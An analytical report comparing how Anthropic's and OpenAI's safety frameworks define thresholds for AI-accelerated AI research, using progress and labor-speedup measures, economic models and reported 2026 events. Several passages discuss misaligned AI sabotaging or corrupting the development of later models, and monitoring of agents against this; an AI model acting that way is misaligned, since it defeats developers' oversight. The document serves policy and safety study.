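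In Anthropic's footnote, training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, so algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Anthropic's 2x threshold for overall progress would then take effect at the same point as Davidson's 3x threshold for software progress, assuming that Davidson's "software" is equivalent to Anthropic's "algorithmic efficiency". The footnote doesn't define exactly what efficiency includes. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of progress, Anthropic's threshold would take effect first, when algorithmic progress was 2.5 times as fast.

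The two thresholds can give different results when training compute stops growing. A software speedup of 3 would still meet Davidson's threshold, but in the footnote's example it would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast as before the shortage, which is too little to meet the threshold in version 3.4. Davidson's threshold is better at detecting AI's contribution when something else is slowing progress, while Anthropic's is closer to measuring how quickly models improve, which is what evaluators and governments have to keep up with.

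A threshold on pace also suggests limiting the pace as a remedy. Davidson proposes that companies work out how fast they could safely advance their AI, and commit not to exceed that pace unless they would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Anthropic has since adopted a modest limit of this general kind. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post.

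### Whether the alarm comes too late

The obvious objection is that a company can observe fast progress only after it has happened. By the time the company can show that two years of progress took place in one year, it has already built the models that the safeguards were supposed to be ready for.

Anthropic has acknowledged much of this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published five days after version 3.1 took effect, concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had done so well on the most objective tests that they were no longer much use for judging its limits. That left subjective reports from staff and trends in performance, which Anthropic called "highly noisy and backward-looking". The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed the extra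 gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research.

The longer a company observes progress before deciding, the later the warning comes. Davidson wants an early warning at 2x, well before the 3x he considers dangerous. His main test is three years of normal software progress in 18 months, because a lucky streak is less likely to trigger the warning over a long period. He would accept one year of progress in six months if it is highly likely that AI is responsible. Anthropic's definition corresponds to two years of progress in twelve months.

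The table shows how fast progress would already be when each test is met (own calculations). The figures assume that the pace was steady and then began to rise smoothly, and that the company can measure progress perfectly and without delay.

| Progress the company must observe | Pace by then, if the pace doubles every year | Pace by then, if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 normal year in 6 months | 2.4x | 2.8x |
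| 2 normal years in 12 months | 2.8x | 3.7x |
| 3 normal years in 18 months | 3.2x | 4.6x |

The first test would be met about three months after the pace actually reaches 2x, the second after five to six months, and the third after seven or eight. On these assumptions, Davidson's 18-month test would give its early warning only after software progress had passed the level he considers dangerous. The six-month version would still give some notice, but a noisy measurement could more easily trigger it falsely.

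Real measurements would add to the delay. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its stock market listing that it had not always recognized a significant acceleration immediately, and warned investors that it might not recognize a future one in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Defenders of a progress threshold can reply that 2x is supposed to come early in a much larger acceleration. In version 3.4, Anthropic says the aim is to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Doubled progress is a sign that the loop has started, and the worst dangers would come later, when progress might be five or ten times as fast. A delay of a few months would then be acceptable if the loop took years to build up, but it could use up most of the warning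 time if the loop took only months.

This aim also explains why a one-time speedup that soon wears off would not be enough under version 3.4. Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could. The stricter wording excludes more temporary speedups, but it also requires the company to make another judgment before it acts, and there would be little evidence for that judgment at the start of a feedback loop.

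The better reply is that the company doesn't have to wait, because Anthropic's threshold has allowed for a forecast since at least version 2.1. That version said the acceleration could be "observed or projected", and later versions say "observe or expect". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic used this option on November 10, 2026, when it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, although it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's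 research is heading.

The announcement shows that a progress threshold can take effect before a company has observed a full doubling, though it is less clear that this one took effect early. In the same month, METR, which Anthropic had agreed to let assess its models and safety practices, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If METR measured the same kind of progress, Anthropic was already close to the doubling it had forecast. However, Amodei said at the end of November that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, though it might be able to in the near future. If he is right, the threshold took effect while people were still involved in building new models, which is roughly what Anthropic intended.

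Forecasts work less well if the acceleration is sudden. A single new model might take software progress from well below 2x to above 3x, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Davidson adds a second warning sign, which is AI that can do enough AI research tasks on its own that it might soon make software progress three times as fast. A company might choose ten such tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them could not speed up progress much. The test would need to make it very unlikely that a model could fail and still cause a large speedup, but it would not need to predict the speedup accurately. It could provide a warning before progress had changed at all, though a model might also pass it without being able to speed up progress much.

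Forecasting also requires a company to estimate the labor speedup, which a progress threshold was supposed to replace. To predict a doubling in the pace of progress before it happens, the company has to estimate how much its next models will help researchers, and then how much faster progress will become as a result.

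## The case for a threshold on research labor

If a company has to estimate its labor speedup before it can forecast progress, it could base its threshold on that estimate and skip the uncertain conversion to progress. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt uses labor speedup for another reason. He wants to describe how capable an AI is, and the pace of progress also depends on other factors, such as how much a shortage of chips slows research and how much progress comes from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. People who agree about what an AI can do may still disagree about those factors.

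He considered measuring only algorithmic progress, which would leave out training compute. But the result would still depend on experiment compute, and he saw little benefit in this measure for misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. An AI that does most of a company's research has many chances to tamper with the next model, even if a chip shortage delays that model by a year.

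Davidson proposed a threshold on software progress, but he accepts part of this argument. He warns in a note for Forethought that a misaligned AI could subtly corrupt the development of later AIs. He thinks this threat begins well before AI speeds up progress much, so protections should grow with AI's contribution to the work. That contribution can be large before the pace of progress doubles. Kwa estimates that the 3.5x labor speedup needed to double algorithmic progress basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

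### From a junior engineer to a top expert

Greenblatt divides AI systems into four levels. The last column gives his very tentative guess at how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks the AI can handle.

| Level | Labor speedup | What the AI can do | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | 3 | Seems about as smart as a weak junior engineer, but is fast, persistent and very knowledgeable; works closely with people and asks for help on longer jobs | 4 hours |
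| 10x AI | 10 | Seems as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company, though somewhat less reliable | 2 days |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TEDAI) | Perhaps over 30 | Beats top experts at virtually all remote work, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost | Over a year |
| Very generally superhuman AI | No estimate | Far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive work | No estimate |

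The multipliers define the first two levels, and the descriptions are guesses about what kind of AI would produce them. TEDAI is instead defined by its description, and its multiplier is a guess. Greenblatt thinks the labor speedup becomes less useful once AI makes human researchers obsolete, partly because it is hard to predict what such systems would be like. He later wished he had added a level for AI that can fully automate AI research. AI would probably reach that level before TEDAI, which also requires matching people at things like vision that research may not need.

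His guesses about the 3x level now seem to overestimate how much such an AI would help. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's best internal model matched the company's engineers on tasks that took them about five hours, slightly longer than his guess for a 3x AI. Yet he estimated that it sped up engineering by a factor of only about 1.6. The two task lengths aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one covers only engineering work at one company. But a company that had tried to recognize the 3x level from its description might have announced it far too early, so a labor threshold needs an estimate of the multiplier itself.

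That multiplier depends on the conditions under which people use the AI. Greenblatt compares people using the AI with people who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023, so the baseline stays fixed as new tools become common. He also limits AI spending to the amount the company spends on salaries. Without that limit, a company could raise its labor speedup by running the same AI with more computing power.

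The limit may soon matter in practice. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at public prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively (own calculations). OpenAI's real costs are probably lower than its public prices, but some researchers may already use more computation than Greenblatt's definition allows for.

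Chip prices also complicated the definition of TEDAI. Greenblatt originally required TEDAI to cost half as much as human experts. He then realized that AI able to replace experts would push wages down and chip prices up until employers had little reason to prefer one over the other, so even a vastly capable AI might fail the test. One solution he suggests is to use the prices that would have existed if AI had not automated the work. He claims only that the labor speedup avoids many outside influences, and chip prices are one it doesn't fully avoid.

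### One AI at three companies

Suppose three companies have research staffs of the same size and use the same AI, which gives each a labor speedup of 4. One company has half as much experiment compute as the middle one, and another has eight times as much. The table uses the CES formula with equal shares and a σ of 0.5, which makes labor and compute complements, except in the last column, which uses Cobb-Douglas with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 (own calculations).

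| Experiment compute | Pace of algorithmic progress without AI | Pace with AI | Speedup from AI | Speedup under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 2.14 |
| Baseline | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.14 |
| Eight times | 1.78 | 5.33 | 3.0 | 2.14 |

At the company with half the compute, experiments were already waiting for chips, so faster researchers mostly make the queue longer. The company with eight times the compute has more chips than its staff can use well, so the AI supplies the research labor it lacks. If all three companies adopted a threshold at a twofold speedup in algorithmic progress, only the one with eight times the compute would have to act.

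Under Cobb-Douglas, extra compute speeds up research by the same factor with or without AI, so it cancels out of the comparison. Greenblatt's argument against a threshold on algorithmic progress therefore works only to the extent that labor and compute are complements. He thinks AI research is close to Cobb-Douglas, which weakens the argument. If he is right and his exponent is correct, each company would reach a threshold of twofold algorithmic progress and a threshold of a 3.5-fold labor speedup on the same day, however many chips it had. Even then, a labor threshold would not require people to agree on the exponent.

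His argument is stronger against a threshold on overall progress, because it doesn't depend on labor and compute being complements there. Even under Cobb-Douglas, a labor speedup of 4 makes overall progress 1.76 times as fast at a company that gets two-thirds of its progress from algorithms, and 1.57 times as fast at one that gets half of its progress from them. At a company whose training compute has stopped growing, the same labor speedup makes progress 2.14 times as fast as it would be without AI (own calculations). Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress therefore depends on how quickly each company is increasing its training compute.

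Having few chips can also make an AI look more capable than it is. The blog Planned Obsolescence defines AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and technical progress would slow by less than 25%. Suppose that, compared with the company's research labor before AI, AI and staff together provide 40 times as much and AI alone provides 10 times as much. With a σ of 0.5 and baseline compute, firing everyone slows algorithmic progress by only 7%, because chips are so scarce that the lost labor hardly matters, and the AI passes the test. With eight times the compute, firing everyone slows progress by 33%, and the same AI fails (own calculations).

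### New clusters and stolen weights

These differences matter most when a company gains compute after assessing its AI. At the middle company, for example, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast. If a new data center doubled the company's experiment compute, that speedup would rise to exactly 2 (own calculation), and the company would reach a 2x progress threshold without having trained a better model. A labor threshold of 4 or below would already have taken effect, giving the company time to prepare safeguards before the data center opened.

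A progress threshold that counts expected progress, as Anthropic's does, could take effect before a new data center's chips arrive, because the company knows roughly when to expect them. But a company can also move chips from serving customers to running experiments. It could do this much faster than it could build a data center, and perhaps in response to a rival, so a forecast made a few months earlier might not include it.

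Forecasting is even harder if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Suppose the thief has as many researchers as the middle company but eight times the experiment compute. Under the table's assumptions, the thief's algorithms would improve more than three times as fast as those of the company that trained the model. That company might have left its weights poorly protected because its own progress had not sped up enough to require better security.

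Davidson wants security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights and using them to speed up its own AI development. He worries that a worldwide pause could become extremely difficult to coordinate if an incautious state had them. Yet his main warning sign is the developer's own software progress, which is a poor guide to what a better-equipped thief could do. His separate test of whether AI can carry out research tasks on its own would help, because it doesn't depend on how many chips the developer has.

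However, the size of the speedup can exaggerate the danger from a thief. Under the CES formula, the ratio of chips to researchers determines the speedup. A thief with the middle company's chips and an eighth of its staff would also speed up threefold, but only from 0.22 to 0.67 times that company's pace before AI (own calculations). A labor speedup measured at one company also doesn't transfer exactly to another. The thief's staff might need months to learn how to use the model well, or they might gain more than the original researchers because the model supplied skills they lacked.

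Few possible thieves would have more compute than the companies with the most chips, and chip export controls are meant to keep it that way. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to combine these controls with blocks on China's remote use of data centers and strong security for model weights. If compute and labor are complements, chip controls also make stolen weights less useful, because the thief with half the baseline compute gets a speedup of only 1.33. The argument from theft is therefore more persuasive for a small developer with an unusually capable model than for the company with the largest data centers.

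### When compute grows too

Kwa's scenario, in which compute grows eightfold in two years, might seem to support the same argument against progress thresholds. Algorithmic research becomes 5.1 times as fast before AI's own contribution reaches a factor of two. If the number of chips grew smoothly, the new chips alone would double the pace after about a year and a half (own calculation).

The scenario does show that a threshold counting only AI's contribution can take effect very late for the people who have to keep up with new models. When a model arrives early, evaluators have less time, whether the cause is AI or chips. Reports about a company's pace may not separate these causes. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. More chips, more staff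 and better AI could all raise a figure like that.

But a labor threshold would not have solved the problem, because it also ignores growth in compute. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, so a labor threshold at 3.5 would take effect at the same time as the progress threshold. A labor threshold at 2 would take effect earlier, but so would a progress threshold at 1.46, the progress speedup that a labor speedup of 2 produces with these constants. A company that wanted its threshold to respond to the new chips would have to count progress from every source, which is nearly the opposite of Greenblatt's advice to leave compute out.

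The 5.1-fold figure also ignores diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration implies that research effort must grow ninefold over two years just to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, so a 5.1-fold increase would not be enough. But Kwa's calculation leaves out hiring, which would also add to research effort, so progress might well speed up, though by much less than a factor of five.

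### Paying for safeguards when progress is slow

Under a labor threshold, a company might have to adopt expensive safeguards even though its models were improving only slightly faster than before. With a σ of 0.5, a 10x AI would make overall progress only 1.55 times as fast at the middle company and 1.3 times as fast at the one with half the compute (own calculations). The safeguards would slow the company down, and competitors without such a threshold could then catch up.

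Recent examples give some idea of the burden on developers, though none resulted from a labor threshold. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to The National. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states that the company's September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had "a real competitive cost". New monitoring at OpenAI adds a compute overhead of about 20%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

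Safeguards that use a lot of compute reduce the speedup from AI most in the situation where Greenblatt's argument is strongest. Suppose monitoring takes a fifth of the middle company's experiment chips. With a σ of 0.5, the algorithmic progress speedup falls from 1.6 to 1.33, so the company loses nearly half of its gain from AI. Under Cobb-Douglas, it loses less than a fifth of its gain (own calculations).

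Whether the safeguards are worth these burdens depends on their purpose. A labor threshold is a reasonable trigger for protection against theft and for monitoring AI agents for sabotage, but a poor one for a waiting period between models. A waiting period mainly provides time, which a company needs less if its models arrive no sooner than before. Theft protection is still useful at such a company, because a thief with more chips might progress faster with the stolen model. Monitoring is also useful there, because agents could do as much damage to a slow project as to a fast one.

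The labor speedup is an imperfect guide to an AI's opportunities for sabotage because it measures how useful the AI is, not how much freedom it has to act. Researchers could in principle become twice as fast with tools that suggest code for them to read and approve, which would give the AI few such opportunities. They could get the same speedup by handing whole projects to agents and checking little of the work.

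OpenAI proposes setting thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. Like Greenblatt's levels, these thresholds are based on the AI itself and not on how many chips the developer has. Unlike the labor speedup, they also address human oversight directly. But a perplexity score doesn't directly show how much of a company's research an AI could do.

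### Misreported productivity

Labor thresholds also depend on a number that is easy to get wrong. Researchers tend to judge how much AI helps them by asking how long their current work would take without it. Greenblatt guesses that in April 2026 it might have taken 3 to 20 times as long, even though he put the engineering speedup at 1.6. With a threshold at 3, the wording of a survey question could determine whether the company had to act. A company could choose wording that produced a high figure to impress investors or a low one to avoid new safeguards.

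Counting output doesn't solve this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, code written with AI is also generally sloppier and less well understood than code from human engineers, which lowers the real speedup further.

Greenblatt replies that a company could survey people who understand the different meanings of productivity and ask them specifically for the labor speedup. He has also suggested a narrower definition covering only research engineering, which companies could in principle test in trials comparing work with and without AI. That would be easier to measure for now, but he expects it to become less meaningful over time.

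Outsiders could compare the company's estimate with other records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. If a company reported a tenfold labor speedup while its researchers spent their days much as before, outsiders would have reason to question the estimate. But the speedup can't be calculated from these records. The capital share, for example, would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments while its AI stayed the same.

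Better reporting would still leave a gap in the definition. A reader of Greenblatt's post described an AI that is mediocre at researchers' normal work but extremely good at mass-producing training environments for other models. It might provide a labor speedup of less than 2 on the tasks that count and still cause very rapid progress. The reader thought this unlikely in the near future. Greenblatt suggested covering the case with a threshold that a company reaches when either the labor speedup is 2 or overall progress is more than 1.5 times as fast.

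## The case for using both, as in OpenAI's framework

Greenblatt's either-or threshold uses labor speedup and overall progress speedup to detect the same level of danger, while OpenAI's framework uses them for two different levels. The lower level has a labor threshold that calls for better security, and the much higher level includes a progress threshold that can halt development.

It makes sense to tie better security to the labor speedup and a halt to the progress speedup. When AI helps by speeding up researchers, the labor speedup comes before the resulting speedup in progress and is larger. It is also easier to get wrong, because it depends on guesses about how useful the AI is. But a false alarm does little harm if it only makes a company improve its security sooner than necessary. A halt is far more disruptive, so it calls for better evidence, and a large measured jump in the pace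 of progress is harder to dismiss than a survey of researchers.

### What OpenAI's two levels measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with the same researchers' 2024 baseline.

The High threshold describes an increase in research labor through extra staff rather than faster staff. One assistant for each researcher would double the headcount, but the labor speedup would probably be below 2, because the assistants would all be engineers and extra staff are worth less than faster staff. OpenAI's survey suggests that its researchers may already be close to this level. The median answer was that agents were worth 40% of a team's headcount, which amounts to two-thirds of an extra colleague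 for each person (own calculation).

A model reaches Critical if it can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. One, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". This sign tests what the AI can do, as does Anthropic's test of whether models can replace its researchers.

The other sign, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is a progress threshold. It requires that the model cause a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and that the company be able to sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. At the Critical pace, such a step might take four weeks, which implies that it took about twenty weeks in 2024.

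The requirement that the model cause the improvement seems to rule out a speedup that comes only from more chips or staff. OpenAI's models improved much faster at predicting text in 2026, but OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

The safeguards also differ between the two thresholds. At High, OpenAI requires stronger security controls and expects to have made significant progress on the larger investments in safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. At Critical, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

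Security against theft and monitoring for sabotage are both sensible requirements at a labor threshold, but the framework's table of thresholds does not list monitoring under High self-improvement. It does require protection against misalignment when a model that is High for cybersecurity is used internally at large scale. A strong research model may well reach High for cybersecurity too, in which case the omission would make little difference.

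### The gap between High and Critical

Both levels can be compared on one scale using Greenblatt's constants. The table assumes that experiment compute is unchanged and treats High as a full doubling of labor speed, which is probably generous. The 5.3 is Greenblatt's figure, and the rest are this report's own calculations.

| Level | Labor speedup | Algorithmic progress speedup | Overall progress speedup |
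|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High, at most | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's doubling of progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Greenblatt's 10x AI | 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI's Critical, by the lagging indicator | 34 | 7 | 5 |

For overall progress to go five times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve seven times as fast, which requires a labor speedup of about 34. From the High threshold, the labor speedup would have to double about four more times. That would take four years if it doubled annually, or two years if it doubled every six months. Progress could become more than twice as fast in that time without triggering any new safeguards for self-improvement.

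The lower threshold, High, seems sensibly placed. ailabwatch judged in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was not set too high, since models below it are not frightening in this category. The upper threshold, Critical, is harder to assess because nobody knows how much so large an increase in labor would speed up research. Greenblatt offers his formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. With his lower exponent of 0.3, the labor speedup needed for Critical rises from 34 times to more than 650 times, and with his higher exponent of 0.7, it falls to 16 times (own calculations).

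If labor and compute are complements, the lagging indicator may be impossible to reach. Under the CES formula with equal shares, no labor speedup could make overall progress five times as fast if σ were below about 0.74. At a σ of 0.83, a 7.7-fold labor speedup is enough to double the pace of progress, but a fivefold increase would take a labor speedup of nearly 180-fold (own calculations).

Sustaining the pace would be even harder than reaching it, because good ideas would run out faster. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, a company that reached the Critical pace with a labor speedup of 34 would need about twenty times that speedup three months later (own calculation). This is too far outside anyone's experience to be a forecast, but it shows how much harder the threshold could be to meet because the pace must last "for several months".

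The leading indicator matters because a shortage of compute could keep the lagging indicator out of reach. A model that was a superhuman research scientist would still count as Critical. If compute is less of a constraint, the leading indicator may not be met much earlier than the lagging one. Greenblatt guesses that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all remote work would give a labor speedup of perhaps over 30, about where the lagging indicator begins. The leading indicator's main advantage would then be that OpenAI could act without first watching several months of very fast progress.

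### How OpenAI has rated its models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. Of the two, only GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally deployed model at High, which implies that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had not met the threshold. An unreleased model could have met it earlier.

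The blogger gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had reached the High threshold, but doubted that the company's added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they were needed most.

The different ratings show that OpenAI applies a labor threshold to individual models, whereas a labor speedup describes a whole company using all its tools. OpenAI also relies on proxy tests for the speedup. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. A High rating is therefore a judgment about a model and does not mean that OpenAI has measured a near-doubling of its research labor.

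### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long agents ran. It dates from mid-August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI says total agent running time was lower than total human working time until June.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked. But the figure is based on running time, which is an input to research. An agent that watched a training run for eight hours would presumably add a full workday, even if a person would have needed only a few minutes to check on the run. An agent that spent eight hours on a task would presumably add the same amount whether it succeeded or failed.

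The figure doesn't measure labor speedup, which is how much faster people would have to work to get the same work done without the agents. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's ratings also suggest that an agent-workday is worth much less than a human workday. If the two were equal, the agents would have given every researcher the equivalent of three assistants, while the High threshold requires only one. Yet OpenAI did not rate GPT-6 Astra as High, even though it was a stronger model released about three weeks later.

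The figure also doesn't measure how much overall progress has sped up. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than such metrics, partly because researchers will spend more of their effort on the work that agents do worst. Its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

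A speedup of 3.1 has very different implications depending on whether it refers to labor or overall progress. Under Greenblatt's constants, a labor speedup of 3.1 would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, whereas an overall progress speedup of 3.1 would require a labor speedup of about 13 (own calculations). OpenAI's figure is not evidence for either of these estimates.

### Three years of progress before a halt

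A forum post from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the lagging indicator would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate before it took effect. If "several months" means six, and progress jumps from its 2024 pace to five times that, those six months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress, or six to seven generations at four weeks each (own calculations).

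A more gradual acceleration would let even more progress accumulate. If the pace doubled every six months, the company would make about 2.9 normal years of progress before reaching the fivefold pace, and another 3.6 in the six months after. But if "several" meant three months and the pace jumped straight to fivefold, the total would be only 15 months' worth (own calculations). The post also criticizes the framework for not defining "several months" or "generational improvement".

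OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the post, but the framework suggests a defense. The framework describes the indicator as lagging, and OpenAI doesn't have to wait for it if OpenAI recognizes a superhuman research scientist first. The High threshold is also supposed to ensure that preparations are well advanced by then. This defense depends on how well OpenAI can test for a superhuman research scientist, and the framework doesn't specify a test. The GPT-6.2 system card has sections on evaluations for Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but no section with that heading for self-improvement.

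The post proposes that an independent body call a halt when models succeed half of the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that his 10x AI corresponds to two-day tasks and AI that beats top experts to tasks of over a year, so the proposal would add a stopping point between High and Critical. The test would not depend on how many chips a company had, but a model might pass it while helping researchers less than Greenblatt's guesses suggest.

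OpenAI has since moved partway toward outside assessment. One complaint in the post was that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors' initial work focuses on alignment and safeguards, so it may not include deciding whether a model has reached High or Critical for self-improvement.

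A threshold that takes effect on time still has to change what the company does. OpenAI's experience with Critical cybersecurity capabilities suggests that a halt might be hard to enforce. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level, and it then restricted where the model could run. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A halt on one self-improving model might similarly move chips to other research, some of which could still use AI assistance.

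OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after finding that evidence. At the lagging indicator's pace, that would be enough time to develop a new generation of models.

Competition could also weaken the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective. This clause is poorly suited to self-improvement, because a rival can use a model to speed up its research without releasing the model.

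### The revision OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18, 2026, that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. As of early December, OpenAI appeared not to have published a new version, so the 2025 wording of High and Critical still applied.

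OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. These measures do not depend on a self-improvement rating, so they provide some protection between the High and Critical thresholds.

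It is unclear whether the revised framework will keep a progress threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* places self-improvement under loss of control and describes three tiers of capability without specifying a speedup. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds that would use perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also recommends perplexity for comparing developers.

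OpenAI could use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a fixed measure for the lagging indicator. It would compare how long its models took to achieve the same improvement in perplexity in 2024 and now. But OpenAI's own example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. That training can greatly improve what a model does without making it much better at predicting text, so a fivefold speedup in this kind of progress might barely show up in perplexity.

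## Whether scarce compute limits the gain from faster researchers

The labor speedup OpenAI would need to reach its Critical level, or Anthropic to double its rate of progress, depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily research labor can replace experiment compute. The lower σ is, the more a shortage of compute limits progress, however fast researchers work.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ twice from the same data on what AI companies bought, obtaining one value far above 1 and the other near 0.

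### What companies bought as compute got cheaper

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use compute in place of people would respond by buying far more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions would keep its old mix. The estimating equation turns this into a number:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

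The method works only if companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research they want to do.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed add up to only 25. They give each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't distort the slope.

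Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took average wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how much computation those chips could do.

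Research compute was the hardest input to measure. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each company used to train its models in a year, then assumed that research compute was always a third of that total. They took that fraction from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

On these data σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once it includes a rough allowance for errors in the data.

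### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

An experiment that was close in size to the largest models of 2019 would be tiny today. If researchers learn mainly from experiments near the size of the largest training runs, the input that matters is how many of those a company can afford. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces research compute with research compute divided by training compute. This adds a term to the equation:

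ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

The estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, faster researchers with the same number of large experiments would not speed up algorithmic progress.

An example with invented numbers shows why the answer changes so much. Suppose that over several years wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, a company's staff grows tenfold, and training runs and the company's research compute both grow 1,000-fold. Research compute per employee has then grown 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2.

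The result changes if we count near-frontier experiments instead of compute. Each experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much as before. The company can still run the same number of experiments, but that leaves each employee with a tenth as many. Experiments per employee have fallen only tenfold after a 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.5 (own calculations). The same purchases look like a company replacing people with cheap compute if we count compute, or paying more for experiments that people can't replace if we count experiments.

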